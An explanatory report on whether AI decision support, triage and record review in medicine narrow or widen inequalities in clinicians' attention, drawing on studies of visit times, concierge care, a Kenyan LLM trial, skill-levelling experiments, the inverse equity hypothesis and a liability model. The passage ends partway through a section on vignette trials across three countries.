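# Does AI decision support narrow or widen the gap in expert medical attention?

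## Expert attention in medicine and who gets it

AI decision support in medicine is software that gives a clinician advice, warnings or a second opinion about a particular patient. Older versions follow fixed rules, such as alerting the clinician when two drugs interact. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read a doctor's notes and write an answer in ordinary prose. Hospitals, clinics and insurers also use AI for triage (sorting patients by urgency or need) and record review (searching a patient's stored notes, results and images for anything overdue or missed by a clinician).

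All of these tools imitate, at low cost, kinds of attention that wealthier patients already get from doctors. Those patients can buy long visits, quick specialist appointments and a doctor who knows their whole file, which most people cannot afford. AI could spread this attention more widely, or it could leave poorer patients with software while richer ones keep their doctors. The outcome depends partly on what the attention consists of, who has it now and how much good it does.

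Expert attention means the time, skill and thoroughness that a trained clinician gives to one patient's case. When a woman of sixty comes in tired, a clinician with five minutes can measure her blood pressure, ask how she sleeps and order a blood count. With twenty-five minutes, the clinician can also draw out the breathlessness she had not thought worth mentioning, and see from her record that her haemoglobin has drifted down for three years, with each value just inside the normal range. A colleague may point out that a slow fall at her age calls for investigating the bowel. Somebody then has to check, two months later, that the colonoscopy took place. Each of these steps takes a trained person's time, and her diagnosis may depend on any one of them.

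### Who gets it

Visit length is a crude measure of attention. Murphy, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Global health worker visit time variation*, pooled 166 studies and found that visits averaged 21.5 minutes in high-income countries, about 10 minutes in middle-income countries and 8.6 minutes in low-income countries. Only four of the studies came from low-income countries, compared with 124 from high-income ones, and the pool mixes specialists, nurses and pharmacists with general practitioners.

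An earlier review, which Murphy and colleagues cite, covered only primary care doctors. Average visits ranged from under a minute in Bangladesh to over 20 minutes in Sweden, and about half of the world's people had visits of five minutes or less. Both extremes are somewhat doubtful, because the Swedish figure rests on 48 visits from a 1992 study and the Bangladeshi one dates from 1994. A count of 600 Bangladeshi visits in 2015 gave a figure of two minutes, which is still very short. A visit under about five minutes leaves time for little more than triage and a prescription.

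Doctors are also scarcer where visits are short. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The average for the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, was 3.9 in 2023, thirteen times as many. Numbers vary within the OECD too, from 2.4 in Türkiye to 5.5 in Austria, according to its *Indicator overview*. National averages also overstate how many doctors rural areas have, since health workers cluster in cities, according to Our World in Data. With doctors this scarce, patients in Kenya often see a mid-level health worker, a clinician with shorter training than a doctor's. Kenyan clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask.

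The gap in expert medical attention comes partly from a lack of paid jobs, not only a lack of skill. The World Health Organization's African office estimates in *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* that the region has 46 percent of the health workers it needs, while about 943,000 trained workers had no job in 2024. Software can make up for missing training, but it does not fund the salaries needed to employ these workers.

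Rich countries ration expert attention through waiting times and insurance. For AMN Healthcare's *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times*, callers asked 1,391 doctors' offices in 15 large US cities for the first free slot for a new patient. The average wait was 31 days overall and 23.5 days in family medicine. It ranged widely by city, with an average of 67 days in Boston and 13 in Atlanta. AMN is a staffing company and has a financial interest in physician shortages. It also called at most 20 or so offices per specialty in most cities, so the figures for single cities are rough. For poorer patients, the more important finding is that only 53 percent of the offices took Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In dermatology, 26 percent did. Waits also differ between rich countries. In *General Practitioner Time Availability Per Inhabitant Per Year*, 70 percent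 of Canadian general practitioners thought their patients often waited a long time for a specialist, against fewer than 15 percent in Switzerland and the Netherlands.

Julian Tudor Hart, a general practitioner in a Welsh mining village, named the general pattern the inverse care law. In *The Inverse Care Law*, Tudor Hart (1971) argued that the availability of good medical care "tends to vary inversely with the need for ..." (quoted in Warren (2018), *Julian Tudor Hart*). He added that the law holds more completely the more medicine is exposed to market forces.

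When Tudor Hart made this argument, Britain had had a free National Health Service for more than twenty years, yet class differences in care remained. He drew on surveys showing that doctors in middle-class districts had shorter patient lists than those in working-class ones, and that nearly five times as many of them had access to physiotherapy. Three times as many middle-class as working-class patients complained about how fully doctors explained their illnesses, which Tudor Hart took as a sign that they expected more explanation and usually got it. Between 1961 and 1967, the share of people in England and Wales living in areas short of doctors rose from 17 to 34 percent. Doctors who could choose where to work chose pleasanter places, and well-equipped hospitals attracted still more staff and equipment. Tudor Hart conceded that much of the evidence was not statistical. Still, since a free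 health service did not remove these differences by itself, there is no obvious reason to expect that free software would.

### Buying more of a doctor

Concierge medicine openly brings back payment for greater access to a doctor. Patients pay a yearly fee, usually on top of insurance, and the doctor keeps a short patient list and offers same-day appointments and longer visits. Scientific American reports a 2020 poll in which more than one in five of the top 1 percent of US earners paid extra for direct access to their doctor. Healthcare Economist's *The rise of concierge medicine* (2025) quotes a *Health Affairs* study that found the combined number of US concierge and direct primary care sites grew by 83.1 percent from 2018 to 2023. Direct primary care is a related model in which patients pay the practice a flat fee for their care. Over the same years, the share of clinicians at these sites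 who were physicians fell from 67.3 to 59.7 percent, so even people who pay the fee are somewhat less likely than before to see a doctor.

In a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Health Economics*, the economists Adam Leive, Guy David and Molly Candon studied what patients get when they pay a yearly fee to see a concierge doctor. They followed more than 800 US doctors who switched to this model through one large company. The fee averaged $2,400 a year, and a typical doctor went from about 2,500 patients to under 600. Among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over, about 28,000 paid the fee and stayed with their doctor, and 123,000 left.

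Patients who stayed with their doctors after the switch to concierge care did get more time. Dinerstein, a physician, reports in *Concierge Medicine*, a commentary on the paper, that 15-minute visits became rarer after the switch and 25-minute visits more common, although 40-minute visits also became rarer. Neighbourhood income was a better predictor of who joined than health was, and the patients with the highest expected costs tended not to join. Spending on the care of those who stayed rose to between 30 and 50 percent above its earlier level. One year after the switch, it was over 25 percent higher than in a comparison group, according to Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania where David and Candon are fellows. Concierge care had little effect on deaths, adding less than two days of life on average over five years.

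This finding may not settle the question. Dinerstein notes that five years is a short window for people of 65, and that the largest company in this business chooses which patients to invite, preferring those with good insurance and few medical problems. An older study also found the opposite on spending. *Personalized Preventive Care Reduces Healthcare Expenditures Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries* (2014) compared members of MDVIP, a concierge network, with non-members on the same kind of privately run Medicare plan. Members had fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions, and their care cost $86.68 less per month in the first year and $47.03 less in the second. Both studies compare people who chose to pay with people who did not, and the two groups probably differ in ways that insurance files don't record. The 2023 study has the advantage that the date of the change depended on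 the doctor.

If the 2023 result is right, cutting a doctor's list to a quarter of its old size barely lengthens the lives of insured older Americans, and the benefit that AI might spread more widely looks small. But these patients already had a regular doctor and were healthier than average, and going from fifteen minutes to twenty-five differs from going from two to ten. Where the change is larger or the patients sicker, there are hints of a real effect. *Strong primary care and patients’ survival* covered about 1.37 million people. Those in a programme that gave them nearly 14 primary care contacts a year, against 9 for the rest, had a death rate about 2 percent lower over five years. Dinerstein cites a study in which emergency visits, admissions and deaths rose by roughly 4 percent among patients whose primary care doctor retired. Agweyu and colleagues point out that in low- and middle-income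 countries, 60 percent of the deaths that health care could have prevented happen to people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. An extra minute of competent attention probably does the most good where such attention is scarcest.

Concierge care also disadvantages the patients it leaves out. A doctor who cuts a patient list from 2,500 to 600 leaves about 1,900 people to find another doctor. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a US shortage of 17,637 primary care physicians and quotes Leive's concern about "crowding out people who have lower incomes and are sicker".

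### What AI can supply, and who checks it

An AI triage tool scores patients using information such as symptoms typed into a form, vital signs, an X-ray or past insurance claims. The clinic uses the scores to order a queue or, with a cut-off, to decide who gets a service at all, such as a place in a programme with a dedicated nurse. Because triage adds no expert time, giving more to patients with high scores leaves less for everyone else. Who gets that time therefore depends largely on what the score predicts.

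Record review software does reading that clinicians seldom do because it would take them an hour per patient. It searches notes, letters, laboratory results and scans, often for a clinic's whole patient list overnight, and flags missed care, such as a cancer screening three years overdue or a repeat scan that was recommended but never booked. This saves reading time, but someone still has to phone the patient and find an appointment. The software also finds only what has been recorded, and people who move between clinics or skip visits have sparse records.

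An AI model gives a second opinion by reading the clinician's notes while the clinician is still deciding, then returning possible diagnoses, questions worth asking or a warning about the planned treatment. In the Kenyan system that Agweyu and colleagues tested, the LLM works inside the electronic medical record, responds to what the clinical officer has written and raises a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful, though the officer can ignore it. Some other tools wait until the clinician asks, which avoids interrupting busy clinicians but doesn't help those who see no reason to ask.

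For each of these uses a clinician may check the output closely, loosely or not at all. The possibilities form a scale.

| What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|
| Answers when a clinician asks | Makes every decision |
| Comments on every case without a request | Makes every decision, and may ignore the comment |
| Drafts a diagnosis, reply or prescription | Approves or changes each draft before it goes out |
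| Replies to the patient or acts at once | Checks some or all cases afterwards |
| Handles a defined group of cases and hands over the rest | Sees only the cases handed over |
| Advises the patient directly | Takes no part |

In supervised AI, a qualified clinician reviews the AI's advice before it affects the patient's care, as in the top three rows. AI is unsupervised when its advice reaches the patient or leads to action without that review, as in the bottom row and for most patients in the row above. A check after the event falls in between, because it may catch an error but perhaps too late for that patient. Clinics that sell quick access through AI can fall almost anywhere on this scale.

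A tool may get less supervision than its official description implies. A clinician who has to approve three hundred drafts a day will not read them all with care. In triage, a nurse may review every patient near the top of the list while nobody looks at those the score put at the bottom. Those patients have had unsupervised AI, even if the tool is officially supervised. Supervision also takes expert attention, and the clinics with the least to spare are the ones the tools could help most.

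### Which gap, and how to measure it

People who say that AI will narrow "the gap" in expert medical attention may mean different gaps. The gap may be between patients, such as rich and poor patients of the same hospital, or between clinicians, such as a clinical officer and a specialist looking at the same case. It may also be between countries, or between institutions, such as a university hospital and a safety-net provider (a US hospital or clinic that mainly serves uninsured people and those on Medicaid). AI can narrow one of these gaps while widening another. A tool that brings weaker clinicians up to the level of stronger ones narrows the gap between clinicians, but it widens the gap between institutions if only wealthy hospitals can install it.

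Measuring the size of the gap is a separate difficulty, because the absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. If clinicians miss a serious diagnosis in 10 of every 100 rich patients and 20 of every 100 poor ones, the absolute gap is 10 percentage points and the relative gap, the ratio of the two rates, is 2. If both groups then get a new tool and misses fall to 4 per 100 among the rich and 12 per 100 among the poor, the absolute gap shrinks to 8 points but the relative gap grows to 3. Poor patients gain more, with 8 fewer misses per 100 compared with 6 for rich patients, but they go from twice as likely as rich patients to have a diagnosis missed to three times as likely.

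The result changes again if we count correct diagnoses instead of failures. Correct diagnoses rose from 90 to 96 in one group and from 80 to 88 in the other, so the ratio between the groups fell from about 1.13 to 1.09. A report that a gap "narrowed" therefore means little without each group's rates before and after.

Reach, the share of a group that receives a tool, matters as much as the tool's effect on those who receive it. A tool could prevent 10 misses per 100 poor patients who receive it and only 5 per 100 rich ones, yet still widen the gap between the two groups. If it reaches 30 percent of the poor and 80 percent of the rich, it prevents 3 misses per 100 poor patients overall and 4 per 100 rich patients, widening the gap by one miss per 100. A study confined to clinics that all have the tool will not show this.

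### Reading a trial

Clinics that adopt a new tool early tend to be better run or better funded than those that do not, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence of the tool's effect. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people or clinics to the tool at random. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

In a cluster-randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with the LLM (52 officers) or without it (51). They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who has just read the LLM's advice on one case cannot forget it for the next. Each officer's habits affect all of their patients, so the trial's 9,347 patients provide less information than 9,347 patients randomized individually.

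The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 in the other. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, which is 102/4,591, or 0.0222, in the LLM group and 94/4,560, or 0.0206, in the other. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1.08. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means fewer failures with the tool. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks when events are rare, but it exaggerates the difference when they are common. For example, if a risk falls from 80 to 60 percent, the ratio of risks is 0.75 and the odds ratio is 0.375.

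Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 after adjusting for clinic and officer, compared with a raw ratio of 1.08. The two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the LLM and 401 without, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with many LLM patients, the raw count would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is a standard step meant to correct for this, but it changes the ratio enough to justify some caution about the exact figure.

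The odds ratio of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, which runs from a 45 percent cut in the odds of failure to an 8 percent rise. This is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Strictly, if researchers ran the same trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the result is not statistically significant. The trial cannot rule out either that the tool has no effect or that it is useful.

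To learn whether a tool helps poor patients more than rich ones, researchers have to estimate its effect in each group and subtract one from the other. If each group is half of the trial, each estimate has twice the variance of the overall result, so the difference between them has four times the variance. The trial would therefore have to include about four times as many patients to measure that difference as precisely as the average effect.

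Confidence intervals account only for chance. *Strong primary care and patients’ survival* reports a lower death rate among patients in the programme, with a hazard ratio (a ratio of death rates over time) of 0.978 and an interval from 0.968 to 0.989. The interval is narrow because the study was very large. But patients were not randomly assigned to the programme. If people likely to live longer were also more likely to enrol, in ways the researchers could not adjust for, a larger study would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

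## Why AI might narrow the gap and why it might widen it

Expert attention is scarce because the half hour a cardiologist spends on one patient's second opinion is taken from other patients. Software doesn't have this limit. According to Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, running a trained model for one more patient probably costs little, whereas a second opinion from a human expert can be expensive. If advice costs almost nothing per patient, there is much less reason to ration it, so AI could narrow the gap.

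Price may widen the gap. RadNet, a large US imaging company, began selling an AI review of mammograms in 2023 for $60, paid by the patient, and has since cut the fee to $40. Women who can't afford $40 still go without the review, though the computing for each additional scan presumably costs far less.

### Who gains most from advice

If everyone gets the same tool, weaker clinicians should gain more from it, because they make more mistakes for it to catch. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) formalizes this idea in a model where AI help adds less the more a worker already knows.

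Economists have tested this mostly in office work, and they usually find that AI help improves the weakest performers' work the most, an effect called skill levelling. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices gained 30 percent or more, while the most experienced agents worked slightly faster, with a slight drop in quality. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) suggest that the assistant passed on to new agents what the best ones were already doing.

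A clinical officer and a doctor differ mainly in years of education. A study inside one company is of little help in understanding that difference, since the company has already hired people of similar background. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina outside any firm. Each participant answered an email from an imaginary boss, using several sources of information to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. The researchers randomly chose who got an AI assistant. Without it, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). With it, the lead shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.139. Participants then answered questions about the problem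 without the assistant. The less-educated people who had used it kept part of their gain, but they trailed the better-educated ones by 0.200. A clinic that lost its internet connection would likewise depend largely on its staff's own skill.

The Argentine participants had all the information they needed on the screen, but clinicians seldom do when they see a patient. A clinical officer has to think to ask about night sweats before any software can use the answer.

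At least one field experiment found that AI advice widened the gap between strong and weak performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, researchers gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser built on GPT-4. They detected no average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while owners who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

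Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, try to reconcile these results through the "judgement burden", the expertise a user needs to tell good AI output from bad. The support agents got suggestions modelled on successful colleagues, for a job the tool did well, while the Kenyan owners got open-ended advice and had to choose what to follow. Checking takes knowledge, time and confidence, which the weakest users have least of, so unchecked output should help stronger users more, and output an expert has already checked should help weaker users more. Dang and Nguyen tested part of this on a first-year economics course at a British university. For half of the course, students received AI-made podcasts and quizzes that a named tutor had corrected. Marks rose by 2.34 out of 50 compared with the other half and with the previous year's students, and about three-quarters of that gain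 came from the weakest fifth. No group got unchecked materials, so the weak students may have gained simply from having more to revise with.

If the judgement burden is real, it weakens the case that AI narrows the gap. A clinical officer who sees a red alert and has no senior colleague to ask carries the whole burden, and a patient consulting a chatbot alone carries a heavier one. A supervising doctor could relieve the clinical officer, but the clinic has none to spare.

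When AI narrows the skill gap between clinicians, it also narrows the gap between patients only where poorer patients see the less trained clinicians. That describes rural Kenya better than a US safety-net clinic, where doctors may know what to do but lack the time to do it.

### The alternative to AI

The argument that persuades many doctors compares AI with the care patients get now. In *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, Walker and Gorenstein (2026) interviewed Bob Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, for the health care podcast Tradeoffs. People defend the present system because patients get to see a human being, Wachter said, "but actually they don't". Patients with good insurance can get an appointment with a primary care doctor or a cardiologist, but those without it often can't and end up in the emergency room. *The Business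 of Health with Chip Kahn*, from the US health policy organisation KFF, summarises his view as being that AI doesn't have to be perfect, only better than a system that already fails patients.

Comparing AI with no doctor is fair for a person who would otherwise see nobody, but much less fair for someone who has a doctor, however hurried, and whose insurer wants to stop paying for one.

### Why the better-off may gain first

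The case that AI might widen the gap begins with access to the tool. In *Explaining trends in inequities*, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, which adds a time dimension to Tudor Hart's inverse care law. Under this hypothesis, new health programmes reach better-off people before the poor, so the ratios between the two groups in coverage, illness and death worsen at first. They improve only once illness and death rates among the rich are about as low as they can go and the poor have gained access. Victora and colleagues tested the hypothesis against three sets of data on child health in Brazil. The ratios worsened in some cases and improved in others, while health improved in absolute terms for both rich and poor.

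In a much larger test, *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (2018), Victora, Joseph and colleagues used 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to compare the share of births in health facilities across fifths of the population by wealth. The absolute gap between rich and poor was widest where about half of all births took place in a facility. Where national coverage was low, the richest fifth was well ahead of everyone else, and where it was about 60 percent or higher, the poorest fifth lagged behind everyone else. The gap would peak in the middle if rich and poor followed the same S-shaped curve of adoption, with the poor some years behind, because the curve climbs fastest halfway up.

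There is also evidence for the later phase, in which the poor catch up. *Coverage, Trends, and Inequalities of Maternal, Newborn, and Child Health Indicators* found that in the largest city of each of 38 sub-Saharan African countries, the poor still had lower coverage but were mostly gaining faster. But the poor do not always catch up. In Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, families in one area used a health service run by the research centre ICDDR,B, and families in another used the government's. *Does health intervention improve socioeconomic inequalities of neonatal, infant and child mortality?* found that the gap between rich and poor in newborn deaths grew more in the ICDDR,B area, probably because its maternity care had moved into facilities that richer women used more. The gap in deaths among older children narrowed in the ICDDR,B area and widened in the government area.

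It is uncertain how far this history applies to software. Giving birth in a facility requires a building, a midwife and a road, while a decision-support tool requires a device and a connection, so AI could pass through the unequal phase quickly. However, the hypothesis relies on the rich reaching a limit, and AI tools keep improving, so a wealthy hospital could always be one version ahead. *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region* also limits the pattern to programmes designed without equity in mind. If a health ministry installs a tool in its poorest districts first, the rich need not benefit before the poor.

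Having a tool also doesn't mean people will use it. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, reviews why AI appears to help the disadvantaged much more in experiments on skill levelling than in ordinary use. Experimenters give people the tool, show them how to use it and usually choose a task that suits it. Outside experiments, the people who adopt AI tend to be those already ahead, and even they need support. At 500 firms that bought AI coding tools, only about half of the engineers had started using them 18 months later. Imas describes two possible futures: "catch-up", in which training and falling prices lead everyone to use AI, and "lock-in", in which early users' lead keeps growing.

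A hospital that wants to use decision support well has to test it on its own patients, fit it into the record system and notice when it stops working. Even rich hospitals have few staff for this work. Until a couple of years ago, Wachter's institution had perhaps 10 or 20 people analysing its data, out of about 30,000 employees. A rural clinic may have none. *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (2025) adds that under-resourced providers struggle to afford systems comparable to the ones insurers use to deny claims, so some poor patients may first encounter medical AI when an insurer uses it to deny them coverage. It proposes public funding modelled on the US programme that paid for electronic health records.

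### Paying for software instead of people

Payers have a financial motive to replace clinicians with AI. Wachter thinks health system leaders now look at their wage bills and conclude that "we can't afford all of these humans". Asked whether wealthy people will end up with some human contact and low-income people with almost nothing but AI, he called it "a reasonable guess". He pictures a basic level of care like coach on an airplane, safe and generally effective but impersonal, with human attention for those who pay more. His examples are a psychiatrist at $300 an hour versus a chatbot at $20 a month, and an insurance plan that costs $5,000 more a year because a person gives you your cancer diagnosis.

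Wachter sees little wrong with this if the extra money buys comfort but not better results. He also expects AI to replace no doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years, and points out that his hospital cannot hire radiologists fast enough. But AI can replace clinicians without anyone being dismissed, because a payer can leave a post empty or make patients use a chatbot before it will cover a visit. Patients with money can go elsewhere, but a Medicaid patient in a city where half of the doctors' offices refuse Medicaid has little leverage.

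Skill levelling may even speed this up. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger warns that the workers whose performance AI raises most may also be the easiest to displace. He reports that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment hardly changed. If a health worker with a year of training and a good AI tool performs as well as a clinical officer, a ministry can use such workers to reach more villages, or it can stop hiring clinical officers.

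### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose clinicians make the correct decision for 80 percent of affluent patients and 60 percent of poor patients, and a tool prevents a fifth of the errors wherever clinicians use it. If they use it for everybody, it prevents 4 of the 20 errors per 100 affluent patients and 8 of the 40 errors per 100 poor patients. Correct decisions rise to 84 and 68 percent, and the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 16.

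If the tool reaches 90 percent of affluent patients and 30 percent of poor ones, the share of correct decisions rises by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points among the affluent, to 83.6 percent, and by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points among the poor, to 62.4 percent. Nobody is worse off, and each poor patient who gets the tool gains twice as much as an affluent one, but the gap still grows from 20 points to 21.2.

| Reach, affluent | Reach, poor | Correct, affluent | Correct, poor | Gap in points | Errors among the poor per error among the affluent |
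|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 100% | 84 | 68 | 16 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 30% | 83.6 | 62.4 | 21.2 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 45% | 83.6 | 63.6 | 20 | 2.22 |
| 90% | 60% | 83.6 | 64.8 | 18.8 | 2.15 |

If the tool reaches a fraction A of affluent patients and a fraction P of poor patients, the gap is (80 + 4A) − (60 + 8P), or 20 + 4A − 8P. It stays at 20 when P is half of A, so the tool widens the gap only if its reach among the poor is less than half its reach among the affluent. This is true however good the tool is, because removing a larger share of errors multiplies both gains by the same amount. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the original error rates, here 20 to 40. If poor patients suffered three times as many errors as affluent ones, a third of the reach would be enough to keep the gap from widening.

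That result assumes the tool works equally well in both places. If a poor clinic cannot adapt or check the tool, and it removes only a tenth of the errors there, it prevents 4 errors per 100 poor patients. It would then have to reach as large a share of poor patients as affluent ones just to keep the gap the same. If weaker clinicians act on wrong advice, as the struggling business owners in Kenya seem to have done, the tool adds errors, and using it with more patients makes things worse.

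In the bottom row of the table, the absolute gap has narrowed from 20 points to 18.8, but the relative gap in errors has grown from 2 to 2.15, so whether the gap has narrowed depends on the measure. The relative gap shrinks only if the tool reaches a larger share of the poor than of the affluent. The result can also depend on when the gap is measured. If the inverse equity hypothesis holds, the tool might reach 90 percent of the affluent and 30 percent of the poor in the third year, and 95 and 80 percent in the tenth. The absolute gap would then grow from 20 points to 21.2 and later fall to 17.4, so an early evaluation would correctly show a wider gap and a late one a narrower gap.

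Replacing clinicians with AI produces a sharper disagreement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of poor patients see a clinician and get the correct decision 60 percent of the time. The other half see nobody and do the right thing 30 percent of the time, through luck or a relative's advice. The average is 45 percent. A payer then replaces the clinicians with unsupervised AI for everybody, which is correct 55 percent of the time. The average rises by 10 points, and the gap with affluent patients, who still get the correct decision 80 percent of the time, falls from 35 points to 25. Patients who had nobody gain 25 points, but patients who had a clinician lose 5. A supporter can accurately say that the programme narrowed the gap, and a critic can accurately say that it took clinicians away from poor people and gave them something worse.

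The payer could raise the average further by keeping the clinicians, though. If it offered AI only to the half who had no clinician, the average would be 57.5. If the clinicians also used the tool from the first example, which would take them from 60 to 68, the average would be 61.5. The argument for replacement therefore has to be based on the money saved, and it depends largely on whether that money goes back into care for the same people.

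Replacing clinicians with AI also raises poor patients' average score only where many of them see no clinician. If a share S of poor patients sees a clinician, their average before the change is 60S + 30(1 − S), which is below the 55 that replacement gives only when S is under five-sixths. In a district where nine in ten already see a clinician, replacement lowers the average from 57 to 55. Better software would raise the five-sixths threshold. If unsupervised AI were right more often than the clinicians it replaced, no group would lose on this measure, and any objection would have to concern what the score leaves out, such as a physical examination or someone making sure the colonoscopy happens.

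### Liability for biased tools

Even when every clinic has the same tool, doctors may use it for some patients and not for others. A US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health care providers to discriminate through decision-support tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce disparities. Luan and colleagues mathematically modeled how such a rule affects a doctor and the company that makes the tool.

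In the model, the company sells one algorithm for two groups of patients. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, whose data are scarcer. The doctor must choose between two treatments, one of which is right, and already has some confidence in each. Consulting the AI burdens the patient, for example with a fee or unease, and earns the doctor a payment. It is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision, so the doctor consults the AI only in doubtful cases. A more accurate tool is worth consulting in a wider range of cases.

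Liability enters on one side only. A doctor who follows wrong advice from an unequally accurate tool pays a penalty if the patient belongs to the disadvantaged group. Let b be the benefit of the right treatment, c the patient's cost of AI use, r the doctor's payment per use, θ the weight the doctor gives to personal gain and loss, ℓ the penalty and ρ the tool's accuracy for the group in question. The doctor consults the AI for a share of advantaged patients equal to

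(2ρ − 1) − 2(c − θr)/b

and for disadvantaged patients the share is smaller by 2(1 − ρ)θℓ/b. Since 1 − ρ is the chance that the advice is wrong, this deduction grows with the penalty and shrinks as the tool improves.

A rule meant to protect disadvantaged patients can therefore reduce how often the tool is used for them. But the company earns a fee per use, so it also has a reason to improve accuracy for that group. Under certain conditions, use for disadvantaged patients first falls as the penalty rises, then recovers. Once the penalty is high enough, the company switches to an algorithm that is equally accurate for both groups, and the penalty no longer applies.

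Luan and colleagues give one set of values that produces this pattern, and putting them into the formulas shows how large each step is. With no penalty, the AI is 96 percent accurate for advantaged patients and 74 percent accurate for disadvantaged ones, and the doctor consults it for 82 and 38 percent of them respectively. Raising the penalty lowers use for disadvantaged patients by about a tenth of a percentage point before use starts to recover. When the company switches to equal accuracy, the AI is 84 percent accurate for both groups, and the doctor consults it for 57 percent of each. Here the deterrent effect is tiny, and nearly all the change comes from the redesign, which makes the tool less accurate for advantaged patients. The values do not come from a real product, and others could give a deeper dip.

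A law requiring equal accuracy can also backfire. Improving accuracy costs less for the advantaged group, so the company complies mostly by letting that group's accuracy fall and raises the other group's only a little. The doctor, who earns money each time the tool is used, then uses it for a larger number of disadvantaged patients, including some for whom the small gain does not cover the cost. When the penalty is low and the company's fee is in a middle range, both groups are worse off than under the unequal tool.

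Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to real clinics. It assumes that doctors know the tool's accuracy for each group, which few do, and that they always follow its advice after asking for it. It also leaves out ordinary malpractice law. The groups are those protected by anti-discrimination law, such as Black patients, so the model applies to poor patients only when they also belong to one of these groups. Usage logs could test its prediction that a doctor will consult the same tool in a narrower range of cases for patients who carry extra legal risk. Luan and colleagues also worry that if doctors avoid the tool for these patients, fewer of the patients' cases will enter the data for the next version, which will then serve them worse.

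### What theory cannot settle

Theory can identify the conditions under which the gap narrows, but checking whether a particular clinic meets them requires each group's error rates with and without the tool, and the share of each group whose clinicians use it. Few studies collect these data by income. *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)*, which covers a different field of medicine, distinguishes equity of outreach, coverage and impact, and explains that researchers often skip equity analysis because it requires larger samples and more money. For AI tools, evidence on equity of impact is likely to be the scarcest, because impact takes the largest trials to measure.

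Whether AI adds to clinicians or replaces them is easier to observe. Clinic records show how many clinician visits each group of patients had in the year before and the year after the clinic adopted the tool. If visits fall among patients on public insurance but hold steady among the rest, the payer has probably begun to replace clinicians with software, regardless of any change in the average accuracy of care.

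## Experiments with written cases: do weaker clinicians gain more?

The simplest way to find out whether AI advice helps weaker clinicians more is to show weak and strong clinicians the same patient. This isn't possible in real clinics, because a doctor in Nairobi and a doctor in Maastricht see different people with different illnesses. Researchers therefore use vignettes, which are written patient cases. Each clinician writes down what they would ask, which tests they would order, what they think is wrong and how they would treat it, and experts mark the answers against an agreed list.

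### Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands

*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a preprint from August 2025, reports one such trial, which directly compares richer and poorer countries. Researchers tested 249 doctors in Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands and let about half of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2024. Each doctor worked through four or five primary care cases, from the first questions to follow-up. The score was the percentage of points earned on a checklist based on treatment guidelines suited to the country.

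Doctors with GPT-4o scored 18 percent higher in Kenya (95 percent confidence interval 12.7 to 23.2), 10.7 percent higher in Indonesia (5.7 to 15.7) and 7.2 percent higher in the Netherlands (3.7 to 10.7). These are probably percentage points, since the score is a percentage. The order fits the idea that weaker clinicians gain more, and the gap between countries shrank, most of all between Kenya and the Netherlands.

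The Kenyan gain exceeded the Dutch one by 10.8 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points estimated from the intervals. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The Indonesian gain exceeded the Dutch one by only 3.5 points, with a similar margin, so chance could explain the difference.

A second paper on the same doctors, *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning*, breaks the gains down by stage of the consultation.

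| Gain with GPT-4o | Kenya | Indonesia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 15.1% | 7.9% | 1.4% (not significant) |
| Information gathering | 17.1% | 10.7% | 11.9% |
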